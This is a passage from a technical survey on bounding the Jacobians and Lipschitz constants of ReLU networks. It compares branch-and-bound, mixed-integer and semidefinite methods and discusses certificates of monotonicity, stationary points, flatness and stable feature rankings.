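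With several outputs, discarding the signs loosens the bound further. The Euclidean norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, and opposite signs in different rows can make it much smaller. The first weight matrix of the example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), has a Euclidean norm of √2. Replacing its entries by their absolute values raises the norm to 2, while the ℓ∞ norm is 2 either way. For any n × n matrix that, like this one, has entries of ±1 and orthogonal rows, the Euclidean norm grows by a factor of √n.

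Converting an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant to a Euclidean one requires no new calculation, but the result can be loose. For one output, the same constant is valid in the Euclidean norm because the largest coordinate of an input change never exceeds its Euclidean length. With d inputs, it may be too large by a factor of up to √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. Shi and colleagues restrict their method to the ℓ∞ norm and warn that its bounds may become significantly looser in the Euclidean norm, because bound propagation bounds each neuron separately.

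## Splitting into cases and comparing with exact methods

A single pass of bound propagation gives one bound, and more computing time does not improve it. When time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the bound with branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, bounds each case separately and keeps the worst bound. Each case fixes the slope of an unstable neuron at 0 or 1, so bounding the product of that slope and its gradient no longer requires a chord.

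### Splitting one neuron

Over the full box of the example, the linear relaxation bounds ∂f/∂x₁ by [0.25, 3.25]. The excess of 0.5 at each end comes from the chords for a₁. Fixing the slope d of a₁ gives two cases:

```
a₁ off, d = 0:   ∂f/∂x₁ =  0.75 + s + t   in  [0.75, 2.75]
                 ∂f/∂x₂ = −0.75 − s − t   in  [−2.75, −0.75]

a₁ on, d = 1:    ∂f/∂x₁ =  0.75 + 2s      in  [0.75, 2.75]
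                 ∂f/∂x₂ = −0.75 − 2t      in  [−2.75, −0.75]
```

Both cases give the same ranges, and these are the true ranges over the box. One split therefore removes the whole error.

At a kink, d may take any value from 0 to 1, but checking d = 0 and d = 1 is enough because each Jacobian entry is affine in d when the other slopes are fixed. The Jacobian follows a straight line as d changes, and a norm is convex along that line, so the norm's maximum also occurs at d = 0 or d = 1. The same argument applies to each additional neuron the method splits.

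In practice, Shi and colleagues split a neuron by changing its pre-activation bounds from (l, u) to (l, −10⁻⁹) in one case and (10⁻⁹, u) in the other. This leaves a small gap around zero, but the two cases still cover every Jacobian that an input in the gap can produce, because all other neurons keep the bounds they had over the whole region.

The method then repeatedly takes the cases with the loosest bounds, splits one unstable neuron in each, and bounds the new cases in a batch. The overall bound is the largest bound of any case, so it can fall only if the loosest case improves. The search ends when time runs out or no case is left to split, and the overall bound is sound at every stage.

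### Choosing the neuron

Splitting the same k neurons in every case produces 2ᵏ cases, so it matters which neurons come first. Shi and colleagues give each unstable neuron a score and split the one with the highest:

score = coefficient × (U − L)²/2

Here [L, U] is the interval for g, the partial Jacobian entry that the neuron's slope multiplies. The second factor is the area between the two chords, which the split eliminates. The coefficient comes from backward substitution and measures how strongly the neuron's product affects the final bound.

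For ∂f/∂x₁ in the example, a₁ has g in [−1, 1] and a coefficient of 1, so its score is 2. The slopes of c₁ and c₂ multiply the known output weights 1 and −1, so L = U for these neurons and both score 0. The method therefore splits a₁. If the target is the norm |∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂|, the product d(s − t) cancels and a₁ also scores 0. Splitting cannot tighten the bound in that case, because 5.5 is already exact.

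The score is only a heuristic, because it ignores how a split affects other neurons. Splitting c₁ would also give the exact ranges for both derivatives, even though its score is 0. The entry s − t lies in [0, 1] when s is fixed at 1 and in [−1, 0] when s is fixed at 0, so its sign is known in both cases and the product at a₁ needs no chord.

### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also split the input box, as alpha,beta-CROWN does by default in bound mode. Smaller boxes give tighter pre-activation bounds, which may make several neurons stable at once. But a split may not stabilize the neuron that causes the error.

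Suppose we halve the example's box at x₁ = 0. In the right half, c₁ is always on, and the linear relaxation gives [1.75, 2.75] for ∂f/∂x₁. In the left half, a₁, c₁ and c₂ are all unstable, so the bounds there remain [0.25, 3.25]. The bounds over the whole box therefore don't improve, whereas splitting a₁ made them exact.

The choice of what to split also depends on the number of inputs. Halving a box along every coordinate produces four boxes in two dimensions, but about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image. Box splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as many controllers, while neuron splitting suits networks with many inputs and few unstable neurons.

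Neither kind of split tightens the bound near the line x₁ = x₂ < 0. On a small box around (−0.5, −0.5), the bound stays at 5.5 instead of falling to 3.5, because one of the cases has c₁ and c₂ both on, though no input in the box turns on both. The method of Shi and colleagues fixes the slopes but does not check whether any input can produce them together.

Such impossible cases may explain a result that Shi and colleagues report for a four-layer synthetic network. Splitting ended after 16 of the allowed 60 seconds with a bound of 12.36, slightly above the exact constant of 12.32.

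### LipBaB and ExLipBaB

An exact method has to discard the cases that no input can produce. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) does this by dividing the input region whenever it splits a neuron into two cases, one for the inputs that turn the neuron on and one for those that turn it off.

They always split a neuron in the first layer that still contains unstable ones. The ReLU slopes in all earlier layers are then known, so the neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs and the cut is a hyperplane. The region therefore stays a polytope, and a linear program can check whether it is empty. LipBaB uses the same check to find other neurons whose state the cut fixes.

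On the small box around (−0.5, −0.5), the case "c₁ on" adds the constraint x₁ − x₂ > 0. c₂ can be on only if x₂ − x₁ > 0, so it must be off. The other case is symmetric, and both give the exact constant of 3.5.

For each case, LipBaB bounds the Jacobian with intervals, as Fast-Lip does, and adds up the worst absolute values. It repeatedly splits the case with the largest bound until that case has no unstable neurons left. The network is affine there, so the bound is the exact norm of the Jacobian. No other case can exceed it, so this norm is the local Lipschitz constant of the whole region. The method works for any ℓp norm and can also compute the constant over all inputs if it starts with every neuron marked unstable.

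Bhowmick and colleagues show that the search creates at most 2p − 1 cases if the region contains p affine pieces. The example has five activation patterns, so the search creates at most nine cases. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and intervals rule out few cases early.

The largest network used to test LipBaB had ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons. For the ℓ∞ norm, the first bound on its Lipschitz constant was 272.4, about seven times the exact value of 39.1. LipBaB took 19 seconds to lower the bound to 63.0 and 60 seconds to prove the exact value.

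Numerical tolerance can make the result inexact, because the linear-programming solver accepts constraints that hold to within 10⁻⁷ and so may keep a case that no input satisfies. Bhowmick and colleagues expect this to be very rare and note that it can only make the reported constant too large. The line in the example could cause this error, because x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 have common solutions if the solver does not enforce strict inequalities.

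*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method from ReLU to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with max-pooling or GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within each group of neurons and is popular in networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Such activations can have more than two affine pieces, so the method checks which pieces the inputs in a region can reach. It treats a neuron as undecided only if those pieces give it different affine functions.

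ExLipBaB also evaluates the gradient at a few random points before the search starts, which gives it a useful lower bound immediately. LipBaB starts with a lower bound of zero and improves it only when it finds a case with no unstable neurons. In the example, ten random points usually include one with the maximum norm of 5.5. Splitting a₁ lowers the interval bound from 7.5 to 5.5, so the search could usually stop there. If the full search would take too long, a user can stop it at any time and keep both bounds.

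### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, does the whole search with a mixed-integer programming solver, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The program contains the input, the neuron values and the chain-rule steps, and its objective is the norm of the gradient.

Each unstable neuron needs a slope variable d that is either 0 or 1. With limits [l, u] on its pre-activation z and [L, U] on the gradient entry g, the following inequalities connect the slope to the input and compute the product y = d·g:

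```
l(1 − d)  ≤  z  ≤  u·d
L·d  ≤  y  ≤  U·d
g − U(1 − d)  ≤  y  ≤  g − L(1 − d)
```

The constraints force z ≥ 0 and y = g if d = 1, and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if d = 0. Since z depends on the input, the solver can choose only combinations of slopes that some input allows.

The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes the slopes as variables between 0 and 1. Jordan and Dimakis restrict each slope to either 0 or 1, which gives the same maximum because the norm is convex in each slope.

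LipMIP gives the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant for a single-output network in general position, and Jordan and Dimakis also describe an extension to several outputs and other norms. Outside general position, the result is still an upper bound but may be too large. In the example, the inputs to c₁ and c₂ are both zero at any point on the line x₁ = x₂ < 0, so the inequalities allow s = t = 1. On the small box around (−0.5, −0.5), LipMIP would therefore return 5.5 instead of 3.5.

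Stopping the solver early gives a valid upper bound. Letting d take any value from 0 to 1 instead turns the problem into a linear program called LipLP. The upper limits on y then become the two planes of the McCormick envelope. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) takes a related approach with quadratic constraints and gives conditions under which its lower and upper bounds equal the exact constant.

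Exact Lipschitz constants can also settle questions that bounds leave open. RecurJac certified larger radii for adversarially trained networks, but those networks might just have been easier to bound. Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant of a small network while they trained it on synthetic data. Adversarial training kept the constant lower than any other method they tried, so in that experiment it did more than make the network easier to bound. Penalising large weights led to a higher constant than training without any penalty.

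### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant without computing the Jacobian. It compares two arbitrary inputs, between which a neuron's pre-activation differs by Δz and its output by Δh. The output of a ReLU moves in the same direction as its input and never by more, so Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron i a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ and looks for the smallest L that satisfies:

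L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

The right side is never negative for an actual pair of inputs, so the inequality implies ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic in the differences, so requiring the inequality for all possible differences means requiring that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite program can handle this constraint.

For a single ReLU, L = 1 and λ = 1 work, because the left side minus the right side is (Δx − Δh)². The bound is exact in this case. In general it is an upper bound, and because it holds for all inputs, it can greatly exceed the Lipschitz constant over a small region.

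Ebihara, Dai and colleagues adapt semidefinite programming to bound the local Lipschitz constant around one input in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023). They describe the ReLU more accurately and derive a test that can prove the computed bound exact. Their programs become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so they also construct a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input. The more recent ECLipsE-Gen-Local reduces the computation by replacing the single large program with a sequence of smaller ones that proceeds layer by layer.

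### Comparing accuracy and time

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far other upper bounds exceed the true Lipschitz constant. They used the same digit and synthetic networks as in their sampling tests. The region extended 0.1 around an image for the digit networks and covered the whole ten-dimensional unit cube for the synthetic ones.

| Method | Digits: time | Digits: excess | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: excess |
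| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipLP | 0.2 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 3 s | 39% |
| Product of layer norms | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |

LipSDP is the best of the inexact methods on the synthetic networks but does worse than Fast-Lip on the digits. The size of the region probably contributes to this, since a bound that holds for all inputs is less loose over a whole cube than over a small neighbourhood. LipMIP's running times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds on the digits.

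Shi and colleagues compared their method with these on networks of increasing width. They trained three-layer fully connected networks on synthetic data with 16 inputs, then bounded the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant around one data point. LipMIP and LipSDP had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the method with splitting stopped branching after 60 seconds. An asterisk marks the upper bound that LipMIP had found when it timed out.

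| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 24.31 (0.05 s) | 33.02 (0.01 s) | 49.39 (0.00 s) |
| LipMIP | 12.13 (16 s) | 102.64* (1,000 s) | 456.89* (1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 21.49 (11 s) | 27.27 (103 s) | no result |
| LipBaB | 12.13 (3 s) | 30.59 (63 s) | 73.71 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 12.38 (17 s) | 20.25 (17 s) | 47.23 (17 s) |
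| Linear relaxation | 12.28 (7 s) | 17.45 (6 s) | 35.66 (7 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 12.13 (8 s) | 16.30 (14 s) | 28.69 (60 s) |

On the narrowest network, LipMIP and LipBaB both prove the exact Lipschitz constant, and the linear relaxation with splitting gives the same value. LipBaB is the fastest of the three. At twice the width, neither LipMIP nor LipBaB reaches the exact constant in the time allowed, while the linear relaxation with splitting gives the tightest bound after 14 seconds. After 1,000 seconds, LipMIP's bound is three times the product of the layer norms, a bound that takes almost no time to compute. An exact method stopped early still gives a valid bound, but that bound can be too loose to be useful.

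They ran the same comparison on networks with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer:

| Method | 4 filters per layer | 8 filters per layer | 16 filters per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 24.38 (0.00 s) | 39.99 (0.01 s) | 51.68 (0.03 s) |
| LipMIP | 9.54* (1,000 s) | 57.88* (1,000 s) | 628.91* (1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 11.03 (730 s) | no result | no result |
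| LipBaB | 5.39 (62 s) | 15.34 (61 s) | 36.40 (82 s) |
| RecurJac | 5.02 (16 s) | 9.02 (17 s) | 38.19 (16 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 4.69 (7 s) | 8.41 (7 s) | 30.28 (7 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 4.69 (8 s) | 8.19 (52 s) | 28.6 (60 s) |

The linear relaxation gives the tightest bounds here even without splitting. It is faster partly because the programs for LipMIP, LipSDP and LipBaB, like RecurJac's, cannot work with convolutions directly. The LipSDP values in both tables are for reference only. Shi and colleagues multiplied its Euclidean bounds by √d, where d is the number of inputs, to make them valid for the ℓ∞ norm.

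The tables show which upper bound is tightest for the wider networks, but not how close it is to the true constant, because there is no exact value to compare it with. The largest gradient norm at sampled points would have given a lower bound on the constant, which would have limited how far off the upper bound could be.

Shi and colleagues averaged their results over 100 test images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The time limit per image was 120 seconds for LipMIP and 60 seconds for splitting, as before.

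| Method | Fully connected, 3 layers | Convolutional, 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 (0.00 s) | 80,240 (0.00 s) |
| LipMIP | 14,219* (121 s) | no result |
| LipBaB | 948 (63 s) | no result |
| RecurJac | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 12,515 (115 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 688 (5 s) | 5,473 (8 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 397 (52 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |

The fully connected network has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer. In Jordan and Dimakis's experiments, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to solve networks of about that size, but those networks classified only two digits, whereas this one has ten classes.

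Splitting lowers the bound by 42% on the fully connected network but by only 0.3% on the convolutional one. When Shi and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points, the average bound fell from 734 to 423 on the fully connected networks and from 4,896 to 4,879 on the convolutional ones. The convolutional network has almost 9,000 neurons, so if many of them are unstable, the few that a verifier can split in a minute account for little of the total error.

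## Certifying local landscape features

Bounds on the Jacobian restrict the shape of the surface that a network's output forms over its inputs. Bounds on individual entries can prove that a region has no peak or valley inside it, that the output always rises with some feature, or that the surface is a plane.

### From bounds to shapes

Suppose a method has proved that ∂f/∂xⱼ lies in [L, U] throughout a box. If we raise xⱼ by t, keep the other inputs fixed and stay inside the box, integrating the derivative gives:

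L·t ≤ change in f ≤ U·t

This rule holds even if the whole path runs along a kink, because f is continuous and there are parallel paths, as close as we like, on which f is differentiable almost everywhere.

If L > 0, then f increases with xⱼ, so a point inside the box cannot be a local minimum or maximum, because a small change in xⱼ can lower or raise f. It cannot be a saddle point either. Every gradient near the point has a j-th entry of at least L, and so does every limit and average of such gradients, so the Clarke set cannot contain zero. The same argument holds with the signs reversed when U < 0.

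The boundary is different because we may not be able to move xⱼ in both directions there. A continuous function has a maximum and a minimum over a closed box, and the certificate implies that both lie on the boundary.

A lower bound L ≥ 0 on the derivative is enough to prove that a function never decreases, but ruling out stationary points requires L > 0. For example, relu(x) never decreases, yet every negative x is a stationary point.

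| What a method proves over the region | What follows for f inside it |
| --- | --- |
| L > 0 or U < 0 for one entry | no stationary point, and f is strictly monotone in that input |
| L ≥ 0 for one entry | f never falls as that input rises, but may stay constant |
| L = U for one entry | f is affine in that input, with the same slope everywhere |
| every neuron is stable | f is affine |
| every neuron of one layer is off | f is constant |

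The example network has regions of the last two kinds. Where both inputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, all five neurons are on and f = 2.75x₁ − 2.75x₂ + 2.25. The flat region lies outside the usual box. Where x₁ ranges from −3.2 to −2.8 and x₂ from 1.8 to 2.2, both a₁ and a₂ are off and f = −3. The last row of the table assumes that every path from input to output passes through the layer, so it does not hold for networks with connections that skip that layer.

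A function may have no stationary point even when the certificate fails. Over the full box of the example, backward RecurJac bounds ∂f/∂x₁ by [−0.25, 3.75]. This interval contains zero, so it does not rule out a stationary point, but the true range is [0.75, 2.75], so there is none. To prove that a stationary point exists, we have to find one, for instance in a region that is provably flat.

### Finding the extremes from the signs

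The linear relaxation certifies both signs over the full box, so f increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂. Its maximum must therefore be at the corner with the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂, and its minimum at the opposite corner:

```
maximum:  f(1, −1)  =   5.75
minimum:  f(−1, 1)  =  −1.25
```

Two evaluations of the network give the exact range, whereas alpha-CROWN's direct bounds on the output are [−2.25, 6.75]. The same method works with any number of inputs if we know the sign of every partial derivative.

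Each certified sign removes one input from the search, so knowing only some of the signs also helps. If we knew only that f increases with x₁, the maximum would have to lie on the edge x₁ = 1. On that edge a₁, a₂, c₁ and c₃ are always on, and f equals 5 − 0.75x₂ − relu(2x₂). Replacing the remaining ReLU with its lower line 0 gives the exact maximum of 5.75. The minimum would lie on the edge x₁ = −1, where every neuron is stable, so its bound is exact as well.

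### Choosing a direction

For any fixed vector v, not only a coordinate axis, the slope of f in the direction v is J(x)·v. If this slope is positive throughout a region, the gradient is never zero there. A method can bound the slope by multiplying the first weight matrix by v before it starts, which replaces the matrix with a single column.

Backward RecurJac fails on both coordinates of the example but succeeds along v = (1, −1):

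```
W₁v    =  (1·1 + 1·(−1),  1·1 + (−1)·(−1))  =  (0, 2)
slope  =  2(s + t + 0.75)   in  [1.5, 5.5]
```

The unstable neuron a₁ contributes nothing to the derivative in this direction. The bound rules out stationary points anywhere in the box. It proves that f rises when x₁ increases and x₂ decreases by the same amount, but not that f is monotone in x₁ or in x₂.

For some networks, no coordinate would work even with exact ranges. Consider this function on the same box:

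g = relu(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 4) + 3 relu(x₁ − x₂)

The first neuron is always on, and the second has an unknown slope d between 0 and 1. The partial derivatives of g are 3d − 1 and 2 − 3d, so each ranges from −1 to 2. Their sum is always 1, so g rises at a constant rate along (1, 1). To certify this, the method has to bound the sum directly, because adding the two intervals gives only [−2, 4].

A sensible first choice for v is the gradient at some point of the region. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the gradient is (2.75, −2.75), which points along (1, −1). One direction may not be enough for a large region. The gradient of the smooth function exp(x₁) cos x₂ is never zero, but it turns through a full circle as x₂ increases by 2π, so every fixed direction fails somewhere on a box that long. Splitting the box solves the problem because each part can have its own direction.

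### Stationary points and network depth

Zhang and colleagues used RecurJac to measure how far from an image a network's gradient can be certified as nonzero. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST digits, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer and leaky ReLUs of slope 0.3 on the negative side. All the networks reached over 96% validation accuracy. For 500 test images of the digit 1 that every network classified correctly, they bounded the gradient of the class 1 output. They recorded the largest ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ radii within which the derivative for at least one pixel provably stayed nonzero.

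The radius was infinite for the two-layer network, so the certificate covered the entire input space. The average radius shrank steadily as the networks became deeper. Zhang and colleagues take this to indicate that optimal adversarial examples, the smallest perturbations that change a decision, are harder to find in deeper networks.

The infinite radius depends on the leaky activation. In a two-layer network, the derivative for pixel k is a sum over the hidden neurons:

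∂f/∂xₖ = Σᵣ W₂[r] · dᵣ · W₁[r, k],   with each dᵣ between 0.3 and 1

Let P be the sum of the positive weight products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The lower bound on the derivative is 0.3P − N, which is positive if P is more than about 3.3 times N. This condition depends only on the weights, so if one pixel satisfies it, or satisfies it with P and N swapped, the certificate holds at every distance from every image.

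The condition is not hard to meet. If all 20 products have the same size and random signs, a pixel qualifies when at least 16 of them have the same sign, which happens for about 1.2% of pixels, or nine of the 784. The pixel need not be meaningful. Some pixels near the border are blank in every training image, so the data do not affect their weights during training, yet one of these pixels could supply the certificate.

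With plain ReLUs, the smallest slope is 0, so the lower limit becomes −N. The upper limit is P, so the interval always contains zero if every hidden neuron is unstable. The same failure occurs at any depth if all the neurons in a single layer are unstable, because setting their slopes to zero makes the Jacobian zero. A method that lets slopes vary freely cannot exclude this case, whichever direction is chosen.

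A plain ReLU network therefore needs paths that run only through always-on neurons. The example has one such path from each input, through a₂ and c₃. When all the unknown slopes are zero, these paths give a Jacobian of (0.75, −0.75), so both derivatives keep their signs even in this worst case.

### Does the surface change, or do the bounds loosen?

The architecture in this experiment lets us check whether deeper networks have stationary points near the images. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.3 is strictly increasing, so we can recover its input from its output. Each later hidden layer maps 20 numbers to 20 numbers and is invertible if its weight matrix is. The first layer maps 784 pixels to 20 numbers, and its outputs can change in any direction if the 20 rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent. The set of weights that violate either condition has measure zero.

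If both conditions hold, a small change to the pixels can move the last hidden layer in any direction. Unless all the output weights for class 1 are zero, one direction raises the output and the opposite direction lowers it. The output therefore has no local minimum or maximum anywhere in the input space, whether the network has 2 layers or 10. Its gradient is also nonzero wherever the output is differentiable, because the gradient is a nonzero row multiplied by invertible matrices and then by a first-layer matrix with independent rows. At a kink in a deeper network, nonzero gradients could still average to zero. The point would then be stationary in Clarke's sense, but not a local minimum or maximum.

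The radii measure only the distance over which RecurJac can prove that some pixel's derivative keeps its sign, so their shrinking is not evidence that minima or maxima move closer to the images. They may shrink because the gradient changes direction more in a deeper network or because the bounds loosen.

Loose bounds very probably account for part of the decline. Shi and colleagues found that RecurJac's Lipschitz bound was only 0.2% above the exact value for a small two-layer ReLU network, but at least six times too high for an eight-layer one. With leaky slopes, a method that bounded each path from input to output separately could certify the entire space only if the positive paths outweighed the negative ones 3.3 to 1 with one hidden layer, 11 to 1 with two, and about 51,000 to 1 with nine. RecurJac does better because it merges paths, but unknown slopes still accumulate with every layer.

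Sampling could show how much the gradient changes direction within a region. If every pixel had a positive derivative at one point in the region and a negative one at another, no coordinate certificate could exist for that region, however tight the bounds. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

The conclusion about adversarial examples also doesn't follow directly, because changing a classifier's decision means closing the margin between two outputs, and the experiment bounded the gradient of only one output. A stationary point of that output may not be a stationary point of the margin, and vice versa. Bounding the gradient of the difference between two outputs would have matched the claim better.

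### Monotonicity in an income classifier

Shi and colleagues applied their linear relaxation to the Adult dataset, which contains census records labeled by whether each person has a high income. They trained a four-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer and examined the first 100 people in the test set. For each person, they varied one feature from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, kept the others fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income output along that line.

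The table gives the percentage of people for whom each method proved that the output rises with the feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decreasing relationship for anyone. The linear relaxation certified more people on every feature, but only by 3 to 8 percentage points, a far smaller advantage than it had on Lipschitz constants of convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues expect a larger gap on larger models and datasets.

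They also conclude that the model learned little monotonicity in capital gain and capital loss. The low percentages cannot support this, because the remaining cases are undecided. Capital gain runs from 0 to 99,999 in this dataset, so the line is long and many neurons may cross their kinks along it, which would loosen the bounds even if the output always rose. Sampling the derivative along the line could show that the output is not monotonic in some of these cases, by finding both a positive and a negative value. The network is piecewise linear along the line, so tracing the pieces could also decide every case exactly if there are not too many pieces.

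Certifying that the high-income output rises also doesn't guarantee that the predicted probability of a high income rises. If the network has a separate output for each of the two income classes, that probability depends on the difference between the outputs, so it falls if the other output rises faster. To certify how the probability changes, a verifier should bound the derivative of the difference.

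The certificates also cover only changes to one feature at a time. For example, raising either input of x₁ + x₂ − 3 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) alone from 0 to 1, starting at (0, 0), increases the function steadily from 0 to 1, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −1. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending. For one person in the data, the network was monotone in each of the four features that should raise the score, yet lowering several of them together increased the score.

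### Training until the certificate succeeds

To exclude such combinations, Liu and colleagues certify monotonicity over the whole input domain. They look for the smallest value, across all inputs, of the output's derivatives with respect to the chosen features. If this minimum is at least zero, the output never falls when one or more of those features rise and the others stay fixed.

For a network with one hidden layer, a mixed-integer program much like LipMIP's computes the minimum. The answer is exact if the solver finishes, but Liu and colleagues call an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 integer variables. A solver that stops early still gives a lower bound, which is enough if it is nonnegative. Bound propagation also gives a lower bound, so it could replace the solver.

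Their training procedure alternates between two steps:

1. **Train with a penalty.** The loss includes a term that punishes negative derivatives at 1,024 random points of the domain, with new points at each iteration.
2. **Try to certify.** If the smallest derivative is provably nonnegative, training ends. Otherwise, they increase the weight of the penalty and return to the first step.

The basic penalty always left the smallest derivative slightly below zero, so the paper adds a small positive constant b. Its formula, max(b, −∂f/∂x)², cannot have the intended effect because it stays constant until the derivative falls below −b. A penalty that starts when the derivative falls below b, such as max(0, b − ∂f/∂x)², would provide the missing margin above zero.

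For deeper networks, the mixed-integer program may become too large, so Liu and colleagues divide the network into blocks of two layers and certify each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, but a monotone network can contain blocks that are not. In the example network, f increases with x₁ everywhere in the box, but the value entering c₂ decreases with x₁ wherever a₁ is off. Because c₂ has a negative weight in the output, the two decreasing steps combine into an increasing one. The block test therefore fails, although Jacobian bounds on the full network can certify that f increases with x₁. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by training every block to be monotone, which restricts what the network can learn.

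A network can also be monotone by design, so that it needs no certificate. The simplest way is to allow only nonnegative weights. Liu and colleagues point out that such a ReLU network is always convex, so it cannot represent an increasing function that levels off. On 27 test functions of two variables, their certified networks had a lower average error than both nonnegative-weight networks and deep lattice networks, another monotone design.

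More flexible designs exist. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces Max-Monotone Networks, which take the minimum of several small monotone networks and can approximate any monotone function. They serve as barrier certificates, functions that prove a system never reaches an unsafe state. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the ordinary ReLU architecture and uses automated theorem provers to find violations of monotonicity, which guide both training and prediction. Post-hoc Jacobian bounds suit a trained network that its user does not want to change, but they can fail to prove monotonicity where it holds.

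### Flatness over the weights

Zhang and colleagues describe their depth experiment as a study of the "local optimization landscape", a phrase that more often refers to the training loss as a function of the weights. A certificate about the surface over the inputs gives no information about the training loss surface, so a network can have no stationary point near an image and still have many in its training loss.

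Bound propagation can be applied to the weights too. In the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues treat the weights as uncertain nodes of the computation graph, just like the inputs. A linear layer then multiplies two uncertain quantities, so it needs a relaxation of its own. The result is a guaranteed upper bound on how far the loss can rise when the weights move from their current values θ₀ by at most ε in Euclidean distance:

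loss(θ₀ + Δθ) − loss(θ₀) ≤ C(θ₀),   whenever ‖Δθ‖₂ ≤ ε

If the loss at θ₀ is already close to zero, it cannot fall much further, so the upper bound is the only one that matters. Xu and colleagues also train networks to minimise the sum of the loss and C(θ₀), which favours weights surrounded by low loss. Many researchers suspect that such flat regions lead to better performance on new data. Xu and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and do not try to prove this.

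The criterion is "zeroth order" because it constrains the value of the loss and assumes nothing about its gradient or its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The certificate therefore does not show that θ₀ is a minimum, or even a stationary point.

Other work estimates flatness instead of certifying it. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures how much the robust loss rises under average and worst-case changes to the weights, and computes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The robust loss is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. Average flatness of the robust loss correlated with the robust loss itself at 0.85, compared with 0.27 for flatness of the ordinary loss. The worst-case figures come from gradient searches, which may miss the most damaging change. They are therefore lower bounds on the true rise,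 while auto_LiRPA gives an upper bound.

Extending the gradient graph to derivatives with respect to the weights would give a first-order certificate, which bounds the slope of the loss. It could not certify curvature, because a function with small values and slopes can still bend sharply. For example, 10⁻⁶ sin(10⁴x) never exceeds one millionth and its slope never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 100.

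Slope bounds limit only a function's average second derivative over an interval. If the slope stays in [L, U], it can change by at most U − L between two points a distance h apart, so the average second derivative between them is at most (U − L)/h in absolute value. All of that change may occur at one place. This is normal for a ReLU network as a function of its inputs, because the second derivative is zero inside each affine piece and the slope changes only at the kinks. For smooth functions, certifying curvature requires applying the chain rule a second time and bounding the Hessian itself.

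## Uses in explanation, control and differential equations

A common way to explain a network's decision at one input is to rank the features by the absolute values of their partial derivatives. The ranking may change at a nearly identical input. Jacobian bounds over a region around the input can prove that the ranking stays the same throughout that region.

### When the top feature stays on top

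Suppose a method has bounded ∂f/∂xⱼ by [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] over the region for every feature j. The absolute value of this derivative then has its own limits:

```
smallest possible:  mⱼ = max(Lⱼ, −Uⱼ, 0)
largest possible:   Mⱼ = max(|Lⱼ|, |Uⱼ|)
```

Feature j ranks first throughout the region if mⱼ > Mₖ for every other feature k. In that case mⱼ is positive, so the derivative with respect to feature j also keeps its sign. For a group of features, such as the top five, the smallest mⱼ inside the group has to exceed the largest Mₖ outside it.

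This test can fail even when the ranking is stable, because two derivatives may share the same unknown slope. The function relu(x₁ + x₂) + x₁ + 0.5x₂ has derivatives 1 + s and 0.5 + s, where s is the slope of the ReLU. Their ranges, [1, 2] and [0.5, 1.5], overlap, but the first derivative is always larger by 0.5. A method can prove this kind of ranking by bounding gⱼ − gₖ and gⱼ + gₖ, where gⱼ and gₖ are the two derivatives. If both are positive, then gⱼ > |gₖ|. The sum and the difference are each the slope of f in a fixed direction, so a method can bound them by adding or subtracting columns j and k of the first weight matrix. If gⱼ is negative, the same test applies to −gⱼ.

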